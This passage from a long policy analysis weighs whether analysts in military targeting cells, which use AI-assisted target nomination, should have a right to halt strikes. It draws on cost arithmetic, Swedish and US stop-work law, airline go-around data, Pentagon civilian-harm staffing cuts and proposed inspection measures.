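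Human Rights Watch wants states to go further and impose an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system until stronger safeguards exist. It argues that withdrawing a tool that was fielded too early is not enough, because nobody should test a tool's behaviour on real people. That is a fair criticism of Hudson's rule, which takes effect only after grave harm. But the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March 2026, so a moratorium looks unlikely in the United States. A cell that keeps using such tools would still need a way to stop individual strikes.

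### The US defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress has considered related safeguards. The May 2026 subcommittee text of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI systems that influence decisions to use force, including systems that develop targets, match weapons to them and recommend attacks. The policies would have to cover operator intervention, ways to override a system, records for audits, and periodic review. A separate section would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents.

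The bill would not require the Pentagon to suspend any operation while it writes these policies. Twice a year until the end of 2032, the Pentagon would have to report to Congress's defence committees on the systems it had reviewed, including whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. No level of civilian harm would automatically trigger a suspension, and the bill does not guarantee the public an explanation.

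The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier over the war in Iran. By 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, thought the bill could pass if it were combined with other legislation (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). On 7 December, senators were still preparing to release the text, while House Republican leaders preferred to consider the bill separately the following week (Political Wire, 2026, *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms*). The bill was not yet law, and it was unclear whether the final text would keep the targeting provisions.

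A power to override a system is narrower than a right to halt a strike. It lets an operator reject the software's recommendation, but it does not clearly help an analyst who doubts a target the commander has already approved. Whoever drafts the Pentagon's new policies would have to add a halt right separately.

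## False halts, delay and deliberate misuse

Commanders have serious reasons to oppose a right to halt strikes. A false halt, which stops a strike that turns out to have been sound, can lead to deaths, possibly including those of civilians.

### What a false halt can cost

Suppose a rocket launcher comes out of a tunnel and aims at a town. An analyst sees figures near it and calls a hold on the strike. The video is too blurred to show who they are, so the strike does not go ahead and the launcher fires. The people it kills in the town are as much civilians as any children near the launcher would have been, but the analyst never saw them on screen.

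Troops waiting for support face a similar danger, and even an exception written for them takes time to invoke. If bombers are already flying through a gap in the enemy's air defences, halting the strike on the last radar covering that gap leaves their crews exposed to missiles.

A halt right also divides command, because the commander answers for the strike but no longer fully controls its timing. If the targeted launcher fires during a hold, the analyst can say the hold was only a question, the officer who had to answer it can blame the video, and the commander can blame both. Armed forces put one person in charge of an operation partly to prevent this.

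False halts become more common as more people have the right to halt a strike. Suppose 30 people can see the evidence for a strike and each would mistakenly halt one sound strike in 100. If they judge independently, together they will halt 26 percent of sound strikes. To keep the total at 5 percent, each person could halt only about one sound strike in 600. The real share would be lower than 26 percent because the same unclear evidence would worry several people at once. Even so, this is a good reason not to give the right to everyone with access to the evidence unless most halts do very little harm.

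A single analyst who opposed a lawful campaign could also slow it down considerably without breaking any procedure. If a hold takes 30 seconds to call and half an hour to answer, the analyst could create eight hours of work for others in eight minutes.

### Where waiting costs little

A stopped assembly line loses output, but the cars stay where they are. On a line that finishes a car every 55 seconds, a five-minute stop means about five fewer cars, which the plant can often build later in overtime. The loss grows steadily with the length of the stop, so a manager can estimate it in advance.

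Delaying a strike on a launcher may do no harm for three minutes, but a longer delay may mean losing the target. The harm therefore depends on whether the hold outlasts the opportunity to strike, and the length of the hold alone is a poor measure of it.

For many targets, a short delay won't matter. A bridge will still be there tomorrow, and a hold that ends while the aircraft is on its way takes up only the reviewer's time. But some fixed targets are urgent. Soldiers may leave a barracks within an hour of the first explosion, and a radar has to be out of action before the bombers arrive. Planners could record for each target when a delay would start to matter, and why. A commander who had to do this for a warehouse would often find that a delay wouldn't matter for days.

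### How many halts would be right

Nobody has published the rates needed to work out whether halting is worthwhile, so this example uses assumed ones. A targeting cell receives 1,000 target nominations, of which 10 are wrong. Staff halt half of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the 990 sound ones. That gives five correct halts and about 50 false ones, so roughly one halt in eleven is correct. At 30 minutes each, the reviews take about 27 staff hours.

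If every good halt prevents a mistaken strike, the cell avoids five mistakes at the price of 50 false halts. Halting then pays if a mistaken strike is at least about ten times as bad as a false halt. In general, the break-even ratio is

(1 − p) × f ÷ (p × d)

where p is the share of nominations that are wrong, d is the share of wrong ones that staff halt, and f is the share of sound ones that they halt. The table changes one input at a time.

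| Changed assumption | Good halts | False halts | Halts that are right | Review hours | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 50 | 9% | 27 | 10 |
| Only 1 nomination in 1,000 is wrong | 0.5 | 50 | 1% | 25 | 100 |
| 60 nominations in 1,000 are wrong | 30 | 47 | 39% | 39 | 1.6 |
| Staff halt 90% of the wrong ones | 9 | 50 | 15% | 29 | 5.5 |
| Staff halt 1% of the sound ones | 5 | 10 | 34% | 7 | 2 |
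| Staff halt 20% of the sound ones | 5 | 198 | 2% | 102 | 40 |

The result depends most on the share of nominations that are wrong. The third row uses a 6% error rate, which is what a confidence score of 0.94 implies, taken at face value. At that rate, a halt right breaks even when a mistaken strike is less than twice as bad as a false halt. A cell with excellent intelligence gains much less from a halt right. Cleaning up the databases would therefore weaken the case for halting, but that is not a reason to leave the errors in them.

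Even if staff caught every wrong nomination, the break-even ratio would fall only from ten to five. Reducing false halts from 5 percent to 1 percent would lower it further. Clearly displaying the date of the last image might prevent some false halts, because analysts could check the date without placing a hold.

The break-even ratio of 10 is too low if some reviews fail and too high if some false halts don't lose the target. A good halt fails if the review reaches the wrong answer, as happened after the crew's question at Kunduz. If reviews catch only half of the mistakes that staff halt, the ratio doubles to 20. But most false halts should do little harm if somebody answers them in time. If only one in ten loses the target, the 50 false halts lose five targets. Even with the weaker reviews, halting is then worthwhile if a mistaken strike is at least twice as bad as losing a sound target.

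Counting lives can reverse the result. Suppose each mistaken strike would kill four civilians, and one false halt in 50 lets a launcher fire and kill ten people. With reliable reviews, five good halts save 20 lives and 50 false halts lead to ten deaths. If one false halt in ten lets a launcher fire, the deaths rise to 50 and halting does more harm than good. By this arithmetic, a halt right is justified for most planned strikes on fixed sites, but it may not be for strikes on launchers about to fire unless the cell can answer within a minute or two.

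The review time looks manageable at the later pace of the Iran campaign, when 1,000 targets took about three days and 27 hours of reviews would come to roughly nine hours a day. But on the first day, American forces hit that many targets in 24 hours, and a single reviewer working without a break would have fallen behind. Holds also tend to arrive in bunches, which would make some waits longer.

If these assumptions are roughly right, most of the holds that analysts call will be mistaken, but calling them may still be the right decision. A commander who disciplined people for false halts would punish ten out of every eleven callers, including nearly all the careful ones. The rule needs another way to recognise misuse, and employment law has several.

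### Stops by Swedish safety representatives

Under Swedish law, a safety representative, whom the local union normally appoints, can order work to stop if it threatens someone's life or health, and managers can't simply override the order. The threat must be both serious and immediate, according to *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, a guide from Arbetsmiljöverket, the country's work environment authority.

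A Swedish safety representative has to ask management to act before stopping work, if there is time. *Skyddsombudets rätt* (Eriksson, 2003), a guide from the Swedish trade union confederation LO, explains that the decision is then the representative's alone. An employer or colleague who ignores the stop may have to pay damages. The representative owes the employer nothing, even if the stop was a mistake. The stop lasts until the employer removes the danger or an official from the Work Environment Authority takes over, and the official can lift the stop or ban the work.

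Disputes over this tool are rare, although it would be attractive to anyone who wanted to obstruct an employer. Arbetsmiljöverket's annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*, counts 112 stops that employers asked the authority to rule on in 2025, up from 76 in 2024 and the most in five years. The average since 2021 is about 97. Sweden has roughly 96,000 union-appointed representatives, according to *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), Arbetsmiljöverket's report to the government on recruiting more of them. That is about one disputed stop a year for every 1,000 representatives.

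The annual report does not say how many stops the authority upheld, and that figure would cover only some of the cases anyway. Officials carried out 51 inspections in connection with the 112 disputes, and in many cases they got the two sides to agree without an inspection or a ruling. In those cases, the employer may have fixed a real danger or given in to a weak complaint to get people back to work. The 112 disputes also exclude stops that employers accepted without going to the authority.

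So the Swedish figures can't show what share of stops were false or malicious, but they do limit how common one kind of abuse could have been. Even if all 112 representatives had acted in bad faith, more than 99.8 percent of all representatives would have had no such dispute that year.

Threats and violence, along with problems in the indoor environment, were the most common reasons for stopping work in 2025. Health and social care accounted for 36 of the disputes and education for 19. A violent patient is certainly an immediate danger, but a sceptic could see this pattern as an emergency rule spreading to everyday problems. In 2021, 30 of the 103 disputes concerned the coronavirus. A shared worry can therefore cause a burst of stops, and a targeting cell should expect a similar one in the weeks after a publicised mistake.

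Swedish representatives also have reasons for restraint that an analyst would not have. Most got the post through their union and have to keep working beside the people they stop. Those colleagues can lose their pay for the duration of a mistaken stop unless the mistake was excusable. According to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, the Swedish Labour Court requires that the representative considered the problem carefully and acted responsibly enough for the decision to be justifiable. The court added that the limits must not be so narrow that representatives are afraid to use their right to stop work when safety urgently requires it.

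Sweden is also a limited precedent because its representatives' right to interrupt work has exceptions for military activity. According to the commentary in an English edition of the *Swedish Work Environment Act*, the Act covers the armed forces in normal peacetime conditions, and these are the only exceptions. The right exists to protect employees, so the exceptions don't settle whether an analyst should be able to halt a strike to protect strangers. But lawmakers who trusted representatives to stop a factory evidently saw military work as different, as opponents of a halt right would expect.

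### Good faith and reasonable grounds

American law protects some workers who refuse a task they believe is dangerous, even if they turn out to be wrong. Under a federal regulation, the worker must refuse in good faith and have no reasonable alternative. The danger must also be such that a reasonable person in the same position would conclude that there was a real risk of death or serious injury and too little time for a government inspection. Where possible, the worker must first have asked the employer to correct the danger.

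The Supreme Court upheld this regulation in 1980, in *Whirlpool v. Marshall*. Two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. The court noted that workers who rely on the regulation still risk discipline if a judge later finds they acted unreasonably or in bad faith.

Honesty alone would be a poor test for a targeting cell, because an analyst who sincerely believed the whole war was murder could halt every strike in good faith. The requirement of reasonable grounds excludes that analyst because the belief has nothing to do with the particular target. It still protects the analyst who saw the bicycles, even if the warehouse turned out to be empty.

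Other American rules differ on how well founded a decision to stop work must be. In 1962 the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Act protected workers who walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop, whether or not walking out was reasonable. In 1974 it was stricter with coal miners who had agreed not to strike. A union that relied on the exception for abnormally dangerous conditions needed "ascertainable, objective evidence" of the danger. Service members are more like the miners, since they have given up the right to walk out. But the purpose of a hold is to obtain objective evidence of danger to civilians, so requiring that evidence first would make the hold useless. The cell can reasonably ask for something observable that prompted the question, such as the bicycles or an old date on an image.

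Some safety rules set a much lower bar for stopping work. The United Steelworkers guide quotes a federal standard for construction cranes under which the operator can stop "whenever there is a concern as to safety" and refuse loads until a qualified person determines that it is safe to continue. This works partly because the operator is a trained person controlling one machine. The refinery agreement at Delaware City, which the guide also reprints, gives every employee the right to stop work but requires them to act in good faith.

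A halt rule could presume good faith and require anyone alleging misuse to prove it. Some people who abuse the right to halt a strike would then escape punishment. Presuming bad faith would catch more of them, but every analyst with an honest doubt would have to think about defending it at a hearing.

### Obstruction on principle

An analyst who thinks a war is wrong might halt strikes to slow it down. American forces can reassign or discharge conscientious objectors, but only those who oppose all war. Someone who objects to one campaign does not qualify, which makes the right to halt strikes more tempting as a means of protest.

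The best protection against misuse is to require an analyst who places a hold to ask a question that evidence about the target could answer, which rules out "Should we be fighting this war?" Once the question is answered, the same analyst should need new evidence to place another hold on that target. This rule could let a wrong answer stand when the analyst can explain the error but has no new evidence. Allowing the analyst to object once to a bad answer reduces that risk.

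A patient obstructer could still find a plausible question for every target. A record of false holds is a poor way to identify this person when false holds are normal. If one hold in eleven is right, an honest analyst who calls ten has an almost 40 percent chance of being wrong every time. Among honest analysts who call 30, about one in 17 would be wrong every time.

Comparing analysts who see similar targets works better. If most analysts halt 5 percent of sound nominations and one halts 40 percent, that analyst will call about eight holds on 20 sound targets while a colleague calls one, a difference that should be visible within a shift. However, an analyst who had discovered that half the database was out of date would produce the same pattern. When an analyst's rate is unusual, someone outside the cell should therefore read the analyst's questions before anyone restricts the analyst.

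While that officer reads, the cell could require a second person to support each new hold from the same analyst. This limits the damage an obstructer can do, but an honest analyst who has noticed something everyone else missed may not find support before the strike goes ahead. A fixed daily quota of holds would be worse, because it could prevent that analyst from calling another hold for the rest of the day.

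Cells could also offer people who no longer want to work on strikes a quick transfer that would not count against them. Commanders already short of trained analysts would lose more, but those analysts would not be much use in a job they were trying to obstruct.

### Halting to avoid responsibility

Self-protection is probably a more common motive than protest. If a cell punishes people for staying silent before a mistaken strike but never questions a false halt, an anxious analyst is safest halting at the slightest doubt. In the table, review time increases from 27 hours to 102 when false halts rise from 5 to 20 percent of sound nominations. Staff might also check less carefully at the start because they assume somebody will call a hold later.

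Making the halt a right rather than a duty removes part of this incentive, because staying silent no longer breaks the rule. But an analyst who sees the bicycles and can't be bothered to call doesn't break the rule either, so ordinary discipline for neglect of duty would have to deal with that.

The person who calls a halt can also help resolve it. A Swedish template for a stop notice, from the document site Pappers (2024), has room for proposed remedies and for whether the representative contacted management before the stop, what management thought and why. Both sides sign it. That much detail is reasonable for a dispute that may last a day. For a planned strike, an analyst could similarly name the evidence that would settle the question and stay available until somebody finds it. When only four minutes remain to strike a launcher, asking the analyst for even one extra sentence could take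 too long.

The Delaware City refinery guarantees pay after a halt even if there was no danger. Some organisations might prefer to penalise false halts, as Sweden's pay rule does indirectly by putting pressure on the representative's colleagues. The refinery's approach suits a targeting cell better, because an analyst whose teammates lose leave or bonuses over a mistaken hold will hesitate when the evidence is weak and the danger is serious.

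Senior officers can avoid responsibility too. If a strike lapses when a hold goes unanswered, the officer who should have answered can avoid the decision by waiting. A commander who would rather not approve a politically awkward target could welcome that. The rule could require the officer to record which piece of evidence was missing at the cut-off and what the cell did to get it. An inspector could then check a sample of lapsed strikes. Officers may have other holds to answer, so it would be sensible to let them write the record when they are less busy.

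### Halt calls from the enemy

Enemies have imitated orders over the radio before. In Operation Corona, which the Royal Air Force began in 1943, German speakers in England posed as controllers of the German night fighters and sent pilots to the wrong places or told them to land. The Germans tried using women as controllers, and the British then brought in German-speaking women. Recognising a voice was poor protection even then, and software can now copy a voice from a short recording.

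The U.S. Air Force's ban on faked "Knock-It-Off" calls in exercises also covers other safety-related words, such as "Safety" and "Chattermark", the call for crews to start their anti-jamming procedures. When somebody begins a message with "Safety, safety", everyone jamming that frequency must stop so that the message can get through. These rules prevent accidents, since a pilot who had learned to suspect halt calls might ignore a real one. But an enemy won't follow them, and exercises under the ban can't teach crews to recognise a fake. Crews could learn this safely in a simulator, using the word that the cell has chosen for combat.

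Encrypted radios and code checks make a halt call harder to fake, but they also make a genuine one more likely to be missed or rejected, because the caller may have an expired code or be outside the system. The aid workers who telephoned the military during the attack on the Kunduz hospital had no code to give. A crew could instead pause for 30 seconds on any halt call it hears, then resume unless a trusted source has confirmed the hold. A faked call would then usually delay the strike by only 30 seconds, though that may be long enough for a launcher to escape. Orders to resume should always require proof that they are genuine, since a faked one could kill people.

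If fake messages keep coming, the crew has to switch to a backup channel. Every analyst's hold must still reach the crew there, so the hold desk needs a second link to the crew from the start. That link also helps against jamming. If the rule is that a held strike lapses when no reply arrives, an enemy could turn a genuine hold into a cancellation by blocking the reply. Second links are expensive and sometimes fail together with the first, so a force that adopts this rule would have to accept losing some strikes.

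Fighters can also fake signs of civilians. Leaving four bicycles outside a warehouse costs very little and requires no access to anyone's radio. If a list of accepted grounds for a hold leaked, fighters would know what to leave at each site. Signs of civilians already oblige an attacker to look again, so this trick works even without a right to halt strikes, but such a right would give fighters more people to fool. Keeping the list secret would help, though allied analysts and contractors without clearance to read it would then have to rely on their own questions.

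Checking the bicycles against a separate source helps here too. Older images might show that they appeared overnight and have not moved since, or hours of drone footage might show nobody there. Either would be a better reason to lift the hold than a report that the enemy has left bicycles outside other warehouses, because that report does not show whether children are inside this one.

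## Why a halt right goes unused or is overridden, and how to tell

Analysts may call no holds at all, even when their commander worries about too many. They can know the procedure and still let a strike go ahead despite a doubt, or they can call a hold and see an officer lift it before anyone has answered their question. The written rule doesn't show whether this happens, so an inspector has to look at what people do.

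### Reasons for silence

An analyst's superiors write the reports that shape the analyst's career, and junior American officers passed over twice for promotion usually have to leave the service. There is little direct evidence of how this affects targeting cells, because people who kept quiet rarely come forward. Gene Tate's experience suggests what they may fear. Tate, an evaluator in the Pentagon inspector general's office, examined a 2019 strike that killed dozens of people at Baghuz, Syria. He told The New York Times that he was forced out after criticising the lack of action. A later review by an Army general found faults in how the military reported the strike, but no breach of the law of war. Tate objected after the strike, and the claim that he was forced out is his own, but a junior analyst could easily conclude from it that objecting can end a career.

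Fear of retaliation extends to safer subjects. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that officials who described cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme insisted on anonymity for this reason, even though the country's top commanders had also opposed scrapping it.

Pressure to produce targets can keep people from speaking up even when no one threatens them. It reportedly kept analysts from updating the entry for the school in Minab. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 in 2024 that superiors kept demanding more targets in Gaza. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by a program called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If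 the officer's account is right, a ten-minute check would have taken as long as 30 ordinary ones.

Even a senior officer may not speak up when he doubts his own partial view. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing 290 people. David Carlson, who commanded a frigate nearby, could see on his own radar that the aircraft was climbing, which did not fit an attack. He told ABC News in 1992 that he had doubted himself because the cruiser had better equipment and an intelligence team, so he thought its crew must know something he didn't. An analyst who has seen one image for a few seconds has even more reason to assume that others know more.

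Software can add to that doubt. The cruiser's combat system had labelled the airliner a fighter, according to Crootof, who blames automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusions. The crew had evidence against the label, including the aircraft's size. A high confidence score on a target nomination could have the same effect.

People also stay silent because they think somebody else has checked. In April 1994, two American F-15s shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Some of the 19 crew members on the radar aircraft controlling the area knew that friendly helicopters were there, but nobody warned the F-15 pilots. Scott Snook, an Army officer who wrote a book about the case, found that responsibility for the helicopters had fallen into a gap between controllers. A targeting cell has several such gaps. For example, the lawyer may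 assume that the intelligence staff looked at a recent image, while the intelligence staff assume that the vetting agencies did.

### Doubts that nobody answers

According to the Navy's investigation, an officer on the Vincennes warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the warning by raising his hand. The ship fired soon afterwards, although nobody had resolved the doubt. The captain had only minutes to decide, and his ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats, so he might well have overridden a formal hold too.

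Toyota's California plant had a milder version of this problem when group leaders restarted the line without asking what was wrong. The equivalent in a targeting cell is an officer who lifts a hold by replying "noted" or "the target is valid".

A unit can also avoid holds by choosing a procedure that doesn't allow them. The American task force behind the Baghuz strike could act with fewer checks when it claimed self-defence. By late 2018 it claimed self-defence for about 80 percent of its strikes, according to an Air Force officer cited by The New York Times. The newspaper also reported that Air Force analysts argued with the task force's strike cell by telephone, and that pilots sometimes refused to bomb its targets. The analysts could not stop a strike themselves and had to persuade someone else to do it.

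### Airline go-arounds

Airline pilots have long been able to break off a landing and climb away to try again, with clear triggers and little risk of blame. This is called a go-around. Airlines set limits on speed, rate of descent, flight path and the position of the wheels and flaps. An approach outside these limits is called unstable, and below a set height, often 1,000 or 500 feet, most airlines require the crew to go around.

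Flight crews rarely break off an unstable landing approach. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, estimates that 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that crews break off only about 3 percent of those. In 10,000 approaches, that would mean about 375 unstable ones and 11 go-arounds, as broken-off approaches are called.

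To find out why, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots about their most recent unstable approach or go-around. They randomly assigned pilots who had experienced both to describe one or the other, which makes the two groups below easier to compare.

| Pilots' answers | Went around | Landed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The approach was risky or unmanageable (scale of 1 to 6) | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| The company would support a go-around (1 to 6) | 5.1 | 5.0 |
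| The company reprimands pilots for go-arounds | 7% | 4% |
| The company reprimands pilots for unstable approaches | 50% | 45% |
| Influence of their own experience on the decision (1 to 4) | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Influence of pressure from peers to land (1 to 4) | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Fear of punishment explains very little of why these pilots landed instead of going around. They mostly thought they could manage the danger, and they rated their own experience as the strongest influence on the decision, followed by the crew's competence. Peer pressure mattered somewhat more to them than to pilots who went around, but company pressure was low in both groups. Afterwards, many of those who had landed thought they had made the wrong decision. The pilots were recalling past decisions, and a safe landing may make an approach seem less risky in retrospect.

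A colleague's prompt seems to matter a lot. Among pilots who went around, 56 percent recalled someone urging the crew to do so, compared with 13 percent of those who landed. Fewer than half of those who landed had discussed a go-around.

The prompt still works only if the person in charge accepts it. Code7700, a website for pilots, discusses the 2019 crash of a Citation Latitude business jet. The pilot flying phrased his doubt as a question, asking his boss in the other seat whether to abandon the landing and go around. His boss immediately and wrongly said no. The jet bounced, ran off the runway and caught fire, though everyone on board survived.

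Many pilots also found the triggers unrealistic. They thought they could still correct excess speed or a steep descent at about 500 feet, and the same limits often applied whether the runway was short and wet or long and dry. Most unstable approaches end without an accident, so each safe landing makes the limit look less important. Crews also reported that about one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. So although continuing an unstable approach breaches policy, not all of the 97 percent that crews continue are mistakes.

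That is a warning for anyone listing grounds for a hold. If nearly every target lacks a recent image and most strikes still seem to go well, analysts will learn to ignore the missing image. They may never hear about the strikes that went badly. They also have less reason than pilots to stop, because a pilot who misjudges an approach may die in the crash. Promising not to blame people who call a halt is necessary but probably not enough.

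Managers had little idea how often crews ignored the policy. In a second survey, of 128 airline managers, 54 gave a compliance rate from their company's own flight data, averaging 44 percent. The gap between that and 3 percent is so large that it is unlikely to be explained by some of them working for unusually careful airlines. Captain William Curtis, who co-chaired the project, told a 2014 safety summit that nothing discouraged crews from continuing and that managers gave them no feedback, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

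Some airlines have done better. A couple told the researchers off the record that their crews complied nearly every time. Porter Airlines doubled its go-arounds from unstable approaches while reducing unnecessary ones, according to a testimonial in a Flight Safety Foundation workshop brochure. If Porter started near the industry rate, though, its crews would still have landed from about 94 percent of unstable approaches. Air Canada kept its targets at 1,000 and 500 feet but added a lower limit of 200 feet for going around, and landings from unstable approaches fell 74 percent. Part of that fall may reflect the new limit, and the pandemic disrupted flying in the same period.

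Blajev and Curtis also recommend calls that crews must make on every approach. If a pilot speaks only when something is wrong, silence can mean that the approach is fine, that nobody noticed a problem, or that the first officer noticed one but was afraid to mention it. A targeting cell could have an analyst read out the date of the newest image before every planned strike, so that a missing call would itself be a warning.

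### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

Since 2025 the Pentagon has lost many of the people who could answer a hold or support the person who called it. Its civilian harm programme, which began in 2022, placed specialists in the regional commands to study who lived near targets. Some acted as a red team and challenged proposed strikes. Defense One reports that by the time the war with Iran began, the programme had shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had asked to keep all 16 of its specialists and said it needed at least nine, but it had only one. Staffing one desk around the clock takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks.

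Officials told ProPublica that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth regarded the programme as "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". The Army's acting secretary called it redundant. *Evolving the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (Finkelstein and Kittrie, 2025) describes a wider drive to cut spending outside 17 priorities, focused on non-lethal programmes that weakened readiness. Finkelstein and Kittrie wanted to keep the programme but accepted that its guidance could unduly constrain troops if misunderstood.

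Every commander Hegseth polled in early 2025 opposed scrapping the programme. Nine chose the mildest of the three options, a 65 percent cut in staff, and the other two asked to keep the programme in full. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of hitting the wrong target and make lethal operations less efficient. A senators' letter published by the Office of Senator Luján (2026) cites reports of cuts of more than 90 percent to these staff at the commands, and links them to a broader disregard for civilian harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) quotes officials as saying that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties. The administration also let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force and broadened the categories of target, according to more than a dozen current and former personnel. As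 a result, fewer senior people may see a strike in advance, so a junior analyst's failing to speak up would matter more.

The missing staff might not have saved the school in Minab. The faulty database entry was years older than the cuts, and a specialist could have missed it too. The programme also had problems before Hegseth arrived. DoD OIG (2026), an evaluation by the Pentagon's inspector general, found that slow hiring and weak oversight had delayed it, and that its steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for each task until December 2024. By February 2025, however, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the programme's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Progress then stalled or reversed, and the Army stopped funding instructors for red-teaming, the kind of challenge the Air Force inspector general had recommended after the Kabul strike.

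The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon might no longer comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy, Elbridge Colby, rejected the request for a compliance plan, replying that the Pentagon had appointed the senior official the law requires, that its civilian protection centre still had full-time staff, and that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. In *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), a former official says the centre had little influence on operations. The Pentagon has also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

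In April 2026, Colby proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the plan was still awaiting a decision in August. In his memo, he argued that the staff were needed to investigate civilian harm, report to Congress and pay victims. All of that work happens after a strike, so the new staff might not be available to respond when someone calls a hold before one.

### Military lawyers and unlawful orders

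In February 2025 Hegseth moved to replace the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said he didn't think they were well suited to the job and wanted lawyers who would give sound constitutional advice without acting as roadblocks. Former military lawyers feared that the dismissals would discourage lower-ranking lawyers from giving unwelcome advice. In September he approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges.

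No public evidence shows how much this has changed the advice that targeting cells receive. NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior lawyer at Southern Command had questioned the legality of strikes on suspected drug boats and that higher officials had overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers who knew about the operations had raised such concerns. The reported objection also concerned a whole campaign, which makes it different from a question about one warehouse.

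That same month, six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, released a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders. President Trump called it seditious. The Pentagon investigated one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and moved to reduce his retirement rank. Hegseth argued that the video sowed doubt and undermined discipline, and supporters of his position pointed out that it identified no illegal order. Kelly and his defenders replied that he had only restated the law. In February 2026 a federal judge blocked the punishment on free-speech grounds, and Hegseth said the government would appeal.

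A junior analyst may not want to call a hold after watching the Pentagon pursue a senator, even though calling a hold does not mean refusing an order. A commander can make that distinction clearer by issuing the halt rule as a standing order, so that anyone who calls a hold is using a procedure the commander has approved.

### What an inspector can measure

The inspector needs direct access to the records. When DoD OIG evaluated the civilian harm programme, officials refused its requests to watch a steering committee meeting and to use the software that tracked progress. One official acknowledged that the tracking data, which Pentagon offices had entered themselves, was incomplete and inaccurate.

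| Measure | Warning sign | How a cell could game it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds per 100 nominations | Far fewer than in similar cells, or a fall when the pace increases | Encourage trivial holds on strikes that nobody needs soon | Read a sample of the questions |
| Rank of callers | Juniors see most of the evidence but call few holds | Record a senior officer's hold under a junior's name | Interview the callers privately |
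| Time to an answer | Many holds lapse, or officers lift them within seconds | Start the clock late, or record "under review" as an answer | Compare the log with radio and chat records |
| Share lifted by the officer who wanted the strike | Any such case, if the rule requires an independent officer | Have that officer's deputy sign | Find out who writes the signer's performance review |
| Later postings of callers | Callers win fewer promotions or leave sooner than similar colleagues | Promote one well-known caller and quietly sideline others | Follow all callers for several years |
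| Drills with planted errors | People notice an error but nobody calls a hold | Warn the staff, or choose easy errors | Let outsiders choose the error and the time |

No published norm exists for the number of holds. In the earlier example with 1,000 nominations, staff called about 5.5 holds per 100, but that figure depended on assumed rates. Setting a quota for holds would make the rate useless, because a commander can always produce more holds by asking for them. It is better to compare hold rates between cells that handle similar targets and find out why they differ.

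Answer times should be reported separately for planned and fleeting targets. Two minutes is a good time for a fleeting target such as a rocket launcher, but a 15-second answer about a warehouse, with six hours left to decide, suggests that nobody checked. The inspector should also count the strikes that were exempt from the rule. If 80 percent of a unit's strikes are exempt as self-defence, a perfect record on the rest is little evidence that the halt right works.

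Postings are the slowest measure, and small numbers make them hard to interpret. Suppose 40 percent of comparable analysts win promotion, but only three of the 12 who called holds do. Chance alone would produce three or fewer promotions almost a quarter of the time, so the low number may not reflect punishment. Pooling data from several commands would help. The inspector can also compare performance reviews from before and after a hold, since a slightly less favorable review can harm a career without mentioning the hold.

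### A count of zero

Suppose the staff of a healthy cell would halt one nomination in 100. If each decision is independent, there is a 37 percent chance of no holds in 100 nominations, so a count of zero is weak evidence of a problem. The chance falls to about 5 percent in 300 nominations, which is less than a day's work at the pace of the Iran campaign. A busy cell that goes a week without a hold therefore almost certainly halts fewer than one in 100.

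A count of zero halts could have several causes. The intelligence may be excellent. Analysts may be settling their doubts with a quick question across the room, much as the water crews handed over jobs without calling it a stop. Or they may be too frightened or too busy to look. Chat logs can help distinguish these causes because they show whether people asked questions and whether anyone changed a plan as a result. If the logs contain doubts that nobody answered, the zero count is a bad sign.

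A count of zero holds is not reassuring even if the cell knows of no mistaken strikes, because some may never have come to light. If a cell has had no holds but several mistaken strikes, and somebody noticed each mistake in time to call a halt, its halt right does not work in practice.

### Drills with planted errors

A drill can show what happens when an error is definitely there. In 2015 undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Routine records could not have shown this failure rate, because they don't include the weapons that screeners miss.

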